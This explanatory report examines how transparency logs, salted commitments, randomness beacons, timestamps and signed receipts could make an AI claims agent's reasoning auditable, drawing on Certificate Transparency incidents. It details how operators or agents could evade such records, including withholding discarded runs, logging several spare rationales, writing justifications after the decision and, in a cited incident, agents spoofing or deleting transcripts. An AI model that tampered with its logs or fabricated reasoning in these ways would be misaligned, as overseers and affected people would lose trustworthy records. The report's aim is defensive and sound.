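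The risk that agents will tamper with transcripts may be another reason to keep the log elsewhere. Brömme cites the investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcripts.

The insurer may still run the log itself if outsiders hold its tree heads. Valsorda describes newer transparency logs in which one party both produces the entries and runs the log. Google's Go Checksum Database, for example, records the name, version and hash of every Go module version that Google observes. Users of such logs check inclusion proofs instead of relying on receipts, and are better protected against split views than users of Certificate Transparency. This newer design is a better model for the insurer than the original certificate logs.

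### What the logs caught, and how late

Ayer writes that misissued certificates usually went unnoticed before Certificate Transparency, and credits the logs with the removal of several untrustworthy authorities. Symantec, for instance, turned out to have issued 187 certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. From June 2016, Chrome required Symantec to log every new certificate, almost two years before it extended the requirement to all authorities.

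Certificate Transparency worked less well in the case of 1.1.1.1. This is the address of a public service, run by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, that translates website names into numerical addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025 the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for it without Cloudflare's permission. Fina submitted them to public logs, where anyone could find them, but Cloudflare did not learn of them until September 2025, more than eighteen months after the first was issued. Fina had revoked five of the twelve within an hour of issuing them. Three were still unrevoked when a post about them appeared on the forum Hacker News on 1 September. Cloudflare then missed two reports sent to its reporting programme, and its team reacted only on 3 September, after a message to a public mailing list.

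Cloudflare operates certificate logs and sells a monitoring service that warns customers about this kind of problem. It blames three failures of its own: its system didn't send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, its filters couldn't cope with the number of legitimate certificates, and because of the noise it hadn't turned on alerts for all its domains. Fina said it had made the certificates for internal tests and destroyed the keys. Cloudflare can't verify this, but found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

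It was also lucky. Browsers insist on receipts, but most programs that use 1.1.1.1 don't, so Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs and those programs would have accepted them anyway, provided they trusted Fina. (Microsoft did by default, while Chrome, Apple and Mozilla did not.)

### Logs that broke

On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of the Yeti 2022 log and calculated a root hash that didn't match the signed one. He traced the error to entry 65,562,066. DigiCert, the certificate authority that ran the log, reported that a single bit had changed before it signed the tree head. Ayer flipped each bit of the correct hash in turn until he found the one that made it match the tree.

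DigiCert couldn't repair the log because it would have needed a certificate with the exact damaged hash, which nobody knows how to construct. It also couldn't publish a corrected root, because it had already signed a different one for the same log size. Chrome retired the log from 21 July. In the notice, *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, O'Brien (2021) found no evidence of fault on DigiCert's part and suggested that a hardware error or a cosmic ray was the cause.

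Other logs have failed for more ordinary reasons. DigiCert shut down its CT2 log because attackers might have obtained the signing key (DigiCert, 2020). In *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*, DeBlasio (2022) announced the retirement of more Yeti logs whose databases had failed. In May 2023, another flipped bit ended DigiCert's Nessie 2024 log.

Ayer counts seven log failures before Yeti 2022, none of which affected people browsing the web. The system's designers expected logs to fail, so certificates carry receipts from several logs. Under Chrome's rules, only one receipt has to come from a log in good standing today. The others still count if Chrome approved the log when the receipt was issued.

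### The system in 2026

Chrome, Safari and Firefox now all require receipts. According to DigiCert, authorities used to have to log only certificates intended for browsers, so a customer could keep others out of the logs. Since 15 June 2026, Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required the authorities Chrome trusts to log every precertificate before issuing the certificate, even if the certificate is for a program that never checks receipts. Chrome never trusted Fina, so the rule wouldn't have covered the 1.1.1.1 certificates.

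The logs are changing because the old design is expensive. Aas writes that Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013. Its old logs cost nearly a million dollars a year in cloud services. Each six-month section took up 7 to 10 terabytes in a database, and readers who tried to download everything sometimes overloaded the database.

The new static logs store the tree as ordinary files, called tiles, with 256 hashes or certificates in each. A finished tile never changes, so cheap file servers can deliver it and readers can assemble the proofs themselves. This would also give the ombudsman a little privacy, because requesting a tile reveals only that she wants something from a group of 256, whereas requesting a specific proof from an old log reveals the exact entry. The version that Let's Encrypt uses adds each entry to the tree before returning the receipt, which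 removes the merge delay and lets the receipt state the entry's position.

Chrome's rules for static logs set a maximum delay of one minute, compared with the usual 24 hours. When Chrome first accepted static logs in March 2025, certificates still needed at least one receipt from an old log (DeBlasio, 2025, *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*). That November, DeBlasio reported static logs from three operators and proposed dropping this requirement (DeBlasio, 2025, *Discussion*). The current policy does not include it. Let's Encrypt stopped adding entries to its old Oak logs in December. Many authorities were already using the replacements, Sycamore and Willow, according to McPherrin (2025, *Let's Encrypt Oak Logs going Read-Only*).

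Certificate logs are temporary. An operator usually divides its log by the certificates' expiry dates and shuts down each part after those dates have passed. *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes* (McPherrin, 2026) describes how Let's Encrypt did this with the 2025 part of its Oak log. In June 2026, a user complained in the thread *DigiCert - Shutdown old 2024 and 2025 logs* (2026) that some logs were too slow for anyone to download between the announcement and the shutdown. DigiCert gave him more time for one set of logs.

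### What the insurer can copy

The insurer could adopt most of this machinery. It could send each commitment to two outside logs, keep the receipts, and have witnesses sign the tree heads. Certificates are public and short, while reasoning is private and can run to thousands of words, but a salted commitment is short and hides the text. Sigsum, a design for logging signatures, similarly logs signed checksums instead of the files themselves, so that the owner of a key can detect when someone else has used it. Witnesses would need no changes because they never read the entries.

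Spam is another solvable problem. Certificate logs accept only certificates from recognised authorities because, as Ayer notes, anyone could otherwise submit an unlimited number. A real commitment looks the same as 32 random bytes, but a log's operator can require a signature from a registered company and either charge each company for its submissions or limit them.

Certificate logs can be short-lived because certificates have little value after they expire. A dispute about an insurance claim can start long after the reasoning was recorded, so a log for reasoning records would have to stay online for years unless the insurer or the policyholder saves the inclusion proof and a tree head with the witnesses' signatures. Anyone who has these, the text, the salt and the witnesses' public keys can then check that the record was logged, even after the log has gone.

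Damage from a log failure is harder to undo for reasoning records than for certificates. A website that loses a receipt when a log fails can get a new certificate, but the insurer can't go back to March and commit again. If a flipped bit like the one in Yeti 2022 hit the entry for step 5, an honest record would fail the ombudsman's check and look altered. The insurer therefore needs a second log from the start and should verify each inclusion proof on receipt, while it can still resubmit the entry.

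### Nobody refuses an unlogged thought

Chrome can enforce logging because a false certificate is useless until a browser accepts it. An agent can act on its reasoning without anyone accepting it first. It can decide that the leak was slow without a receipt from anyone, and that decision takes effect as soon as the letter goes out. Reasoning records are therefore closer to the certificates for 1.1.1.1, which Cloudflare found only because Fina had logged them, even though most of the relevant programs would not have checked whether it had.

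The insurer could program its mail system to send no refusal without a receipt, but it could also make exceptions, because it controls the system. Chrome's enforcement is effective partly because certificate authorities don't control the browser. The nearest equivalent for refusals would be a law or contract under which a refusal letter has no effect unless it carries valid receipts from outside logs. The policyholder could then reject a letter without them, much as a browser rejects a certificate. This would give the insurer a strong reason to log something for each refusal. It wouldn't show that the logged text was the agent's reasoning, or all of it, because a commitment to a blank page would get the same kind of receipt.

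Engineers and lawmakers can arrange for someone to refuse any action that isn't logged, but they can't do the same for a thought that leads to no action or that the agent never writes down.

### Who would recognise a false step?

*What Makes a Log Transparent?* (Lavagnino, 2026) describes transparency logs as a way for users to spot inconsistencies and respond quickly. This works for certificates because someone other than the issuer knows which ones are legitimate. A bank, for example, can search the logs for its own name and compare the results with the certificates it requested. Third parties noticed the certificates Fina had issued for 1.1.1.1, but Cloudflare had to confirm that Fina had acted without permission. Westerbaan did so on Cloudflare's behalf in the thread *Incident Report* (2025).

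The policyholder has no comparable knowledge. In the log, she sees a list of random-looking values and can't tell whether any of them corresponds to a false reasoning step. Labels on the entries, such as a claim number or the type of action, would help her find those about her kitchen floor, but not judge the quality of the reasoning.

If the insurer opened the commitments, she could see that step 5 discounts the plumber's report for a weak reason, and complain about it. But neither she nor the ombudsman could tell whether the agent wrote those words or a claims manager put them there before the recorder made the commitment. A domain owner can recognise a false certificate entry from its text alone, because she knows whether she asked for the certificate.

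Software doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can write a search for bad reasoning comparable to a certificate monitor's search for exact names in a fixed format. Even with that kind of search, Cloudflare missed twelve certificates. A remark such as "The report is short and has no signature" might be sensible about one claim and a pretext about another, and a monitor would need the whole file to tell the difference.

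Tool calls are a partial exception, because they often involve somebody outside the insurer. The policyholder knows that she received a refusal, so she would know that an entry recording a payment was false. The plumber knows whether anyone asked him for a signed copy. If the recorder commits to every tool call separately, the insurer can open each commitment to the person involved without revealing the rest of the record. These people could then act as monitors, checking the entries against what they know happened, as domain owners do in Certificate Transparency.

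For the reasoning between the tool calls, the only other party that might be able to check the record is the model provider, whose servers generated the text. It could compare the insurer's record with its own copy, or sign the text when sending it. The provider can do neither if the insurer runs an open-weight model on its own computers. In that case no outsider has seen the original, and no improvement to the log can give the policyholder something to compare the record with.

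## What a log proves about time

An outside log gives the ombudsman a date for step 5, in which the agent discounted the plumber's report. The insurer may want that date to support three claims: that the text existed by noon on 3 March, that it didn't exist before then, and that the agent wrote it before sending the refusal. A hash in a log supports only the first. The insurer can partly support the other two, but it must include the evidence in the log entry and the refusal letter on the day.

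### No later than

If the log's keeper held the commitment *C* at noon on 3 March, the text used to compute it existed by then. Brömme describes this as proof that a record existed "at or before the commitment time". The relevant time is when somebody outside the insurer first held *C*. If the insurer computes *C* in March but sends it to the log in May, the ombudsman can only be sure that the text existed by May.

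She also can't tell from the log how much older the text is. Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024) point out in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* that somebody could create data and hold it for years before getting a timestamp.

Even so, it is useful to know the latest date by which a record must have existed. Todd gives the example of a data centre break-in in *opentimestamps announcement*. If an intruder got into the insurer's servers on the night of 10 March, he can't have altered any record that the insurer had logged by then, so the auditors can concentrate on later ones. This works only if the date of the break-in is known, and the intruder can still log altered records from then on.

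Todd also warns that someone could timestamp two conflicting versions of a chat and later produce only the convenient one. The insurer could do the same with step 5 if, on 3 March, it already expected a dispute.

### No earlier than

To show that it didn't prepare a commitment in advance, the insurer can include a value that nobody could have predicted. A randomness beacon is a public service that publishes such values on a schedule. The US standards institute NIST runs one, and NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* describes a format in which each value has 512 random bits, a time, a signature and a link to the previous value. New values appear about once a minute. The recorder takes the latest value *b* and computes

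*C* = H(*r* ‖ *b* ‖ *m*)

with a fixed length for *r* and *b*. When the insurer opens *C*, the ombudsman looks up *b* in the beacon's archive. If the beacon published it at 12:00:00, the recorder can't have computed *C* any earlier. *A Web of Blocks* (2018) gives a general rule for both kinds of limit: anything a timestamp refers to came before it, and anything that refers to the timestamp came after it.

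A recent tree head can replace the beacon value if it carries the witnesses' signatures, because the insurer can't predict those signatures without the witnesses' keys. Even a hash of the plumber's report would work, because the recorder can't have made an entry containing that hash before the report existed.

Beacons need some trust too. *Improvements to time bracketed authentication* argues that outsiders can never be certain that a beacon's operator didn't know the numbers long beforehand. An insurer with a friend at the beacon could prepare commitments using values that the public hasn't seen yet. Combining several beacons reduces the risk, since one honest beacon is enough to make the result unpredictable. But the last operator to publish could then choose its number after seeing all the others. To prevent this, each operator publishes a hash of its number before revealing it. At time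 *t* it publishes

(*t*, H(*r*(*t*)), *r*(*t* − δ))

where *r*(*t*) is the new random number, still hidden, and δ is the delay before the operator reveals it.

Kavuri and colleagues also rely on physics, using measurements on entangled photons as the source of their beacon's randomness. Three institutions record their parts of the process in hash chains that refer to each other. In its first 40 days, the beacon produced 7,434 values in 7,454 attempts, or about 186 a day. That is too slow to date a commitment to the minute, but a conventional beacon in the same network publishes every 60 seconds.

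Even a good beacon dates only the commitment. The insurer could take a refusal it drafted in January, add the beacon value from noon on 3 March and commit to both. The ombudsman would correctly conclude that *C* is no older than noon, but the text would be two months old. Having the agent quote the value in its reasoning doesn't help much, since anyone could paste it into an old text.

The value would have to influence the wording. With an open-weight model, the insurer could use *b* to seed the model's random word choices, and a checker could rerun the model with the same seed and input. This would be much better evidence, but the rerun must reproduce the text exactly, which often fails on different hardware.

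### Before the action

The simplest way to show that the agent's reasoning came before the refusal is to put the receipt in the letter. The recorder commits to the six steps, the log returns a receipt for *C*, and the mail program then adds the receipt to the letter and sends it. The insurer can't have finished the letter before it had the receipt, so proving the order doesn't depend on anybody's clock. The policyholder also gets her own copy of *C*.

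The commitment should cover the draft letter as well as the reasoning. Otherwise the insurer could log vague reasons for refusing and attach the receipt to any refusal letter. Brömme lists a mismatch between approved and executed actions among the risks that agent records must address.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) requires this order for every action an agent takes. Before carrying out each action, the system around the agent must commit a package of evidence to an append-only store. The package contains the action, the policy version, the decision and a hash link to the previous entry. This is a sound way to control an agent, but if the operator runs the system, outsiders have to trust the operator, as they do with the insurer's mail system.

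It is hard to show outsiders that a record was logged before an action they don't see, such as deleting a file. The program that deletes the file can require a receipt from the log first, but nobody outside receives that receipt.

### One minute on 3 March

Suppose the agent finishes writing at 12:00:00. The outside log receives the commitment and returns a receipt at 12:00:05, and the insurer emails the refusal with that receipt at 12:00:06. At 12:01:00 the log publishes a new root, signed by a quorum of witnesses.

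| Time | Who could still replace step 5 undetected |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 to 12:00:05 | Anyone who controls the recorder or its files, including the insurer, an intruder and perhaps the agent |
| 12:00:05 to 12:00:06 | The insurer and the log's keeper, if they work together |
| 12:00:06 to 12:01:00 | The same two, but only if the policyholder loses her receipt or nobody checks it |
| After 12:01:00 | The same two with enough corrupt witnesses, and again only if nobody checks the policyholder's receipt |

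During the first five seconds, outsiders have nothing to compare the text with. After 12:00:05, the insurer can't open *C* to a different text. It could still hold back the letter, commit to a better version of step 5 and send the new receipt instead, but the old commitment would remain in the log, and the insurer may have to explain it.

Until 12:01:00, the log's keeper could replace the original commitment, because no published root covers it yet, but the receipt in the policyholder's inbox would expose the swap. If the letter had gone out without a receipt, the insurer and the log's keeper could have changed the record without detection for another 54 seconds.

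The ombudsman can conclude that the insurer committed by 12:00:05 if she trusts the log's clock, or by 12:01:00 if she trusts only the witnesses. (Under *tlog cosignature*, a witness includes a time in its signature and, by signing, states that this was the largest consistent tree head it had seen by then.) If the entry contains the beacon value from 12:00:00, she also knows that the recorder made the commitment after noon. But only the recorder's clock shows that the agent finished writing at noon.

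Frequent publication also limits how far a dishonest log operator can misdate an entry. *Enabling the Long-Term Archival of Signed Documents through Time Stamping* explains that a stamping service can't move a document's date past the values it published before and after that document's round. An operator who publishes every minute can shift an entry by a minute or two, while one who publishes daily could shift it by a day or two.

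### Choosing a clock

Timestamps from the recorder's clock are free and available immediately. They are useful for finding bugs, but they are weak evidence in a dispute because the insurer sets the clock.

A timestamp authority is an outside service that signs a hash together with the current time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), usually called RFC 3161, defines the messages. The baseline policy in *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) requires an accuracy of one second or better.

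Timestamps accurate to within one second cannot prove that the insurer committed before sending the letter, because it sent the letter only one second later. Under RFC 3161, two timestamps normally establish an order only if they differ by more than the sum of their margins of error, which here is two seconds. An authority can promise that all its timestamps are in order regardless of the margin, but putting the receipt in the letter avoids the problem.

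Anyone who steals a timestamping authority's key can issue backdated timestamps. Adams and colleagues suggest that authorities keep a record of every timestamp they issue, or that users get timestamps from two authorities. *Beyond Identity Creation* (2026) generalises the second idea to *n* logs and accepts a submission only if at least *k* of them received it by the deadline, so backdating requires *k* dishonest logs.

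A log's receipt may include a time, but not every log protects that time. Sigstore's *Timestamps* explains that the first version of Rekor, Sigstore's log, took the time from an internal clock that outsiders couldn't check. The time also wasn't part of the Merkle tree, so the log could change it later without detection. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* says that the new version no longer supplies signed times, and users get them from a separate timestamp authority. The new version also processes entries in batches, so a response takes a few seconds. Website-certificate logs issue receipts faster, but older logs of this kind may take a day to add the entry.

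OpenTimestamps, Todd's project, uses Bitcoin, a public blockchain that adds a block of transactions about every ten minutes. The service combines many hashes into a Merkle tree and puts the root into a single transaction, so stamping 10,000 files costs no more than stamping one. In about a second, the user gets a receipt in which the server's operator promises to timestamp the hash. The Bitcoin proof follows a few hours later. The operator could fail to deliver that proof but can't forge it.

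Bitcoin's block timestamps are approximate. Szalachowski (2018), in *(Short Paper) Towards More Reliable Bitcoin Timestamps*, explains that the network accepts a block if its timestamp is later than the median of the previous eleven blocks and less than two hours ahead of the network's clock. A block can have an earlier timestamp than the block before it. Todd thinks the timestamps are very likely accurate to within two or three hours, and almost certainly to within a day.

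Szalachowski narrows this down to about ten minutes by combining the two systems. He gets an authority's timestamp on one block, puts a hash of that timestamp into the next block, and then has the authority stamp that block too, so the second block must have appeared between the two stamped times. If the authority gives the second stamp an earlier time than the first, the user can prove that it contradicted itself.

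| Source of the time | Typical wait | Typical precision | Who could backdate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder's clock | None | Whatever the insurer sets | The insurer |
| Timestamp authority | About a second | A second or better | The authority, or a thief with its key |
| Log receipt | Under a second to several seconds, with up to a day for inclusion | Depends on the log's clock | The log's keeper, within the limits set by published roots |
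| OpenTimestamps | A second for the promise, hours for the proof | Two or three hours | Someone able to rewrite Bitcoin's history |

An error of three hours hardly matters in a June dispute about a letter from March, and Bitcoin has no single key to steal. To date events within the same minute, the insurer needs a timestamping authority or witnesses. It can use both for the same root. *Mandato* (2026), a design for logging agents' actions, timestamps the Merkle roots of its records under RFC 3161. A planned move to qualified timestamps under the EU's eIDAS regulation would give the stamped roots a legal presumption of integrity.

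### How often to commit

The insurer can commit to each token, each step, or the whole run at the end. In one long run, for example, the agent might write 20,000 tokens in 200 seconds, divided into 50 steps, with each receipt taking three seconds.

| Commit after | Commitments | Size | Total wait if the agent pauses for each receipt | Time open to editing before a commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
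| Every token | 20,000 | 640 kilobytes | Almost 17 hours | 0.01 seconds |
| Every step | 50 | 1.6 kilobytes | 2.5 minutes | About 4 seconds |
| The whole run | 1 | 32 bytes | 3 seconds | Up to 200 seconds |

The text would take about 80 kilobytes, so the commitments to single tokens are eight times as large, not counting the salts. The recorder could instead chain the tokens on its own machine and send the latest link every second without making the agent wait. That reduces the messages to 200 and leaves about a second for edits.

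The insurer has little reason to make the window shorter than four seconds, which is already too short for a claims manager to read step 5 and think of something better. A program that automatically rewrites embarrassing sentences could work within four seconds, but it could also get around a shorter window by delaying each token until it had finished. If the insurer rents a model that returns only summaries, it has no raw tokens to commit to.

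The timing of commitments matters more. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) describes receipts created before the input, before and after a tool call, and before the output. A commitment before each tool call stops the insurer from revising the agent's reasoning once it knows the result. If the agent writes that the plumber will probably confirm a slow leak and then asks him, the insurer can't change the prediction after he disagrees. With only one commitment at the end, the insurer could change the prediction at any time before then, and no earlier action could carry a receipt for the reasoning behind it.

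### When the decision comes first

Suppose that at 11:59:40 the agent decided to refuse the claim because a scoring program had flagged the policyholder's postcode. It then wrote six plausible steps about the leak, finishing at noon, and the recorder committed to the text at 12:00:05 as before.

The ombudsman's checks all succeed. The text existed by 12:00:05, the recorder made the commitment after noon, and the letter includes the receipt. These facts don't establish when the agent made its decision. The receipt shows that the reasons came before the letter, but the agent could still have written them to justify a choice it had already made.

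Committing more often wouldn't expose the earlier decision. Commitments to every token would show six steps growing over twenty seconds, just as they would if the agent were still working out the answer. The log could reveal the decision only if it left a separate entry. For example, if the recorder committed to every tool call, the scoring program's result would appear before step 1. If the decision happened entirely inside the model, there would be no call to record.

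Committing before acting rules out reasons that the insurer invents after sending the letter, for instance when the policyholder complains. An outsider could rule out more by controlling when the agent receives information. If an independent claims portal releases the plumber's report only after the log has issued a receipt for the agent's assessment of the photographs, the agent can't have shaped that assessment to outweigh the report. It may still have decided to refuse the claim before opening either file.

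## What a log proves about completeness

The ombudsman now has a text for step 5 that matches its commitment, and a date she trusts. She still doesn't know what else the agent wrote about the kitchen floor. If a session is one run of the agent on one claim, a complete log could mean any of four things, each harder to prove than the one before:

- Nobody has removed an entry since the log accepted it.
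- No entry is missing between the start and the end of a session.
- The insurer has logged every session.
- Each entry contains all the reasoning that belongs to its step.

### Removed entries

Consistency proofs deal with removal. If one links the ombudsman's March root to the June root, every entry from March is still there.

An entry can be in the log and still not reach the ombudsman. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, a design for logging agents' calls to outside services, points out that an inclusion proof shows that one record is in the log, but not that the log returned every record that matched a search. A log that returns ten of twenty matching records passes every check on those ten. Figuera lists three remedies: the log signs a statement that its answer is exhaustive, the user downloads the whole log and searches it herself, or the records go to several independent logs. Downloading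 is practical for commitments, since a million of them take up only 32 megabytes. The ombudsman can recompute the root from her download, and it won't match the log's root if any entries are missing.

### Gaps in a session

The recorder numbers its entries and marks where each session begins and ends so that gaps are visible. Before the agent sees the claim, the recorder logs a signed opening record with the claim's reference and a session number. Each entry carries the session number and its own position. A signed closing record gives the number of entries, which for the kitchen floor claim is seven (six steps and the tool call).

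If the insurer withholds step 5, the positions jump from 4 to 6. If it withholds the last two entries, the closing record still shows a count of seven. If it withholds the closing record too, the session is visibly unfinished. The insurer therefore can't cut the record short unnoticed, which it could do with a bare hash chain. A crash would also leave a session without a closing record, and the ombudsman can't tell a crash from concealment. A rule could treat any session that stays open for more than an hour as incomplete until the insurer explains it.

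Entries also disappear by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the literature covers how to make logs immutable, and examines whether they stay complete under real load. For example, two sub-agents might both read that the last entry was number 4 and then both write a number 5, so one overwrites the other. A single program should therefore assign all the numbers.

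Numbering can't reveal an entry that the recorder never numbered. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) makes a similar point about RFC 5848, a standard for signing system messages. The standard helps a reader notice that a message went missing in transit, but it doesn't specify which stages of a program's work must produce a message. The insurer therefore needs a published list of the events that must be logged, such as every model reply, tool call and tool result. *SCITT-Refusal-Events* (2026), a draft format for logging an AI system's refusals, has a completeness rule that links attempts to outcomes. The log doesn't enforce this rule, so whoever reads the records has to check that they follow it.

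### Eight reasons for one refusal

Extra entries can mislead the ombudsman as much as missing ones. Suppose that on 3 March the insurer has the agent write eight rationales for refusing the claim, including one based on the staining, another on the unsigned report, and a third on a maintenance clause. The recorder commits to each with its own salt, and the log accepts *C*₁ to *C*₈ before the refusal goes out. In June the policyholder's lawyer produces a convincing explanation for the staining. The insurer then opens *C*₃, revealing the maintenance rationale, and never mentions the other seven.

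All the ombudsman's checks succeed. The text and salt match *C*₃, so nobody has changed the text since March, and the log's date is genuine. A binding commitment can open to only one text, but the mathematics doesn't stop the insurer from making several commitments. If each rationale had a 30% chance of holding up against the complaint, independently of the others, preparing eight would give the insurer a 94% chance that at least one would hold up.

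Including a receipt for a single commitment in the refusal letter would force the insurer to choose a rationale before sending the letter. But the insurer could hash all eight rationales into a small Merkle tree and include a receipt for the root instead. In June it would reveal one rationale with an inclusion proof, and that rationale would look like any other record from a batch.

To prevent this, every step can have exactly one slot in the log, with the label

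slot = H(claim reference ‖ session number ‖ step number)

where each field has a fixed length. The log refuses a second commitment with the same label, and the ombudsman accepts only an opening of the form H(*r* ‖ *m*), so a root over eight texts is useless. The insurer must not be able to vary the label. If it could add a fresh salt each time, it could make eight labels for one step. A long random claim reference, which the insurer sends to the policyholder when she first makes her claim, hides the label from strangers but lets her and the ombudsman compute it.

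The ombudsman also has to account for every other commitment the insurer has made. Otherwise the insurer could log seven spare rationales as "test data" and later present one of them as the real rationale, mislabelled by a clerk. She compares the number of entries the insurer signed with the number its sessions account for, and the insurer has to explain any surplus. The insurer also has to name its logs in advance, or it could put the spares in a log nobody checks. If it spreads the eight rationales over eight sessions, the opening records show eight sessions for one claim, and she can ask to see them all.

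The insurer can still have the agent write eight rationales in March and log only the best one. But it has to choose it before it knows what the policyholder will argue, and keep the other seven out of the log.

### Sessions that never reach the log

Suppose the insurer ran the agent four times on the kitchen floor claim. The first three runs recommended paying, the fourth did not, and the insurer logged only the fourth. That session would look complete, because it has an opening record, seven numbered entries and a closing record. Consecutive session numbers wouldn't reveal the discarded runs, because those runs never got a number.

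No improvement to the log can reveal runs that the insurer left out of it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this for a similar case, in which an agent leaves an unauthorised email out of its log. The same argument applies to the insurer. If the agent ran once, the log would have the same bytes, roots and witness signatures as if it ran four times and the insurer logged only one run. Any rule that uses only the log must therefore give the same verdict in both cases. Neither "complete" nor "incomplete" is correct for both, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

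Zhao's model assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents any, so the result holds even for an operator who is dishonest only by omission. Some designers of agent logs accept this limit from the start, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal.

Completeness is much easier to disprove than to prove. One authenticated trace of an unlogged run shows that the insurer's log is incomplete. To show that the log is complete, the ombudsman needs evidence from outside the log that would have exposed any unlogged run.

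### Records in other hands

Accountants face the same problem with a company's books. As Zhao notes, they start from independent sources, such as confirmations from third parties, and check that each item appears in the books. The ombudsman can do the same with evidence of the agent's work held outside the insurer, including the policyholder's letter, the plumber's inbox and the provider's records.

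Zhao gives a made-up example in which an agent's signed log verifies and contains three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four. The auditor can't tell from the mismatch what happened. The agent may have bypassed its own logging, an entry may have been lost, or somebody at the firm may have sent the email from the agent's account. Zhao also counts a gateway as independent if another team at the firm runs it. That might satisfy the firm's own auditors, but a policyholder has little reason to trust an insurer's mail team more than its claims team.

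The provider is the best source for the three discarded runs, because those runs sent no letter and may have contacted nobody else. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied whether outsiders can check the records that agent software keeps. They retrieved one provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and every copy matched, byte for byte, a log they had kept outside the agent software. With copies like these, the ombudsman could search the March calls for the policyholder's claim.

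Billing totals are a weaker substitute. An insurer that settles 3,000 claims a day and uses 20,000 tokens on each would use 1.86 billion tokens in March. Three extra runs would add 60,000 tokens, or one part in 31,000. Retries and tests could easily hide that, unless the insurer can match every call on the bill to an entry in the log. An insurer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers gets no bill from a provider, and its processor hours are an even rougher guide.

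Both sides can also sign the same record during the call. The draft standard *Bilateral Agent Attestation* (Mih, 2026) describes the usual evidence in a dispute between two organisations' agents as two logs, each kept by an interested party, that may not agree. If both sides sign one receipt, neither can later deny the call or change its details alone. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) makes the caller's signature optional.

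In Figuera's design, the service that an agent contacts signs a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. This takes about 0.45 milliseconds of computing per call, and the agent's operator can't forge a receipt without the service's key. Here the owner is the insurer, so for the policyholder's purposes the service would have to encrypt the receipt for the ombudsman instead. Figuera acknowledges that no service had adopted the design by 2026 and that services have no inherent incentive to do so. An agent that contacts no service leaves no receipts, so an empty log could mean it did nothing or worked unobserved.

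### Refusing unlogged actions

Some systems block an action unless it has been logged. *CATP* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, applies this rule on the sender's side, where the software must not release an action if it can't save the audit record. This prevents accidental omissions, but an insurer that controls the software could still release actions without logging them.

The rule is harder to evade if the receiver enforces it. A bank could reject any payment from the insurer's agent that arrived without a log receipt, whatever the insurer's software did. This works only if the receipt is compulsory. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) tested receipts that the receiver issues when it admits a message. The checker accepted 100 cases with a missing receipt, all in the mode that made receipts optional.

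A bank can't catch the three discarded runs, because they included no payment attempts. The provider could catch them by refusing to run the model unless the request came with a receipt for a session's opening record. The insurer would then have to log the start of every run, including those it later discarded.

### TokenProv: matching calls to receipts

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenProv, a protocol that combines two-party receipts with billing. It is designed for customers who buy model calls through a broker, which passes each call to one of several providers. A dishonest broker could bill one genuine call twice and leave out another. Each receipt on the bill would still pass if the customer checked it separately.

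TokenProv works as follows:

1. The customer signs an authorisation that limits the models, the number of calls and the spending.
2. The harness, the software that runs the agent, gives each call a new identifier and signs the call over to the broker, which countersigns.
3. The broker signs the call over to the provider, which countersigns to accept it. Both keep a copy of this handoff.
4. The provider runs the model and signs a receipt that states the number of tokens and the charge.
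5. When all calls have ended, the harness signs a closing record that fixes the full list of events, and the broker and the harness both sign the bill.
6. An auditor matches accepted calls to receipts.

If *N*(*c*) is the number of receipts on the bill for call *c*, the auditor requires

*N*(*c*) = 1 if she has a valid acceptance for *c*, and *N*(*c*) = 0 otherwise.

This includes calls that failed after the provider accepted them. Suppose the harness makes calls A and B, and the broker bills A twice and omits B. Then *N*(A) = 2 and *N*(B) = 0. The duplicate is easy to spot because each receipt contains a hash of the authorisation and the call's identifier, which works like the slot label above. If the broker bills A once and omits B, there is no duplicate. But the provider still has the handoff that the broker signed for B and can send it straight to the auditor, who can then see that an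 accepted call has no receipt.

The ombudsman could apply the same test to the insurer's log. She would check that every call the provider accepted for the kitchen floor had one log entry, and the calls from the discarded runs would fail because they had none. But TokenProv checks one authorised request at a time, so the insurer could start a separate request for each run and show her only one. To detect this, she would need the provider's handoffs for all the insurer's requests in that period.

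Du and colleagues tested the protocol on five models, with eight calls per request. Throughput was 94.4% to 107.4% of an unprotected system's. Signing extra records can't make a model faster, so the figures above 100% must come from variation between runs on the shared processors. The time spent on the protocol's own work is a better measure of its overhead, and it was 54 to 66 milliseconds during each request. With the smallest model, a request took almost 19 seconds, so the delay was well under 1%.

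In the security tests, an attacker could re-sign the harness's and the broker's records, and in some attacks the provider's too. After each attempt, the attacker learned which check had failed. TokenProv's auditor rejected all 1,600 attempts. A simpler system that only authenticated individual records accepted the attacker's first attempt in all 100 rounds. An intermediate version with handoffs and exact matching also rejected all 1,600, which suggests that these checks stopped the attacks.

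The guarantee depends on the handoffs that other parties had kept, which the attacker couldn't alter. It covers only calls for which authenticated evidence reaches the auditor by the deadline. If no holder of a call's handoff submits it and no other record refers to the call, the audit can pass even though the call is missing.

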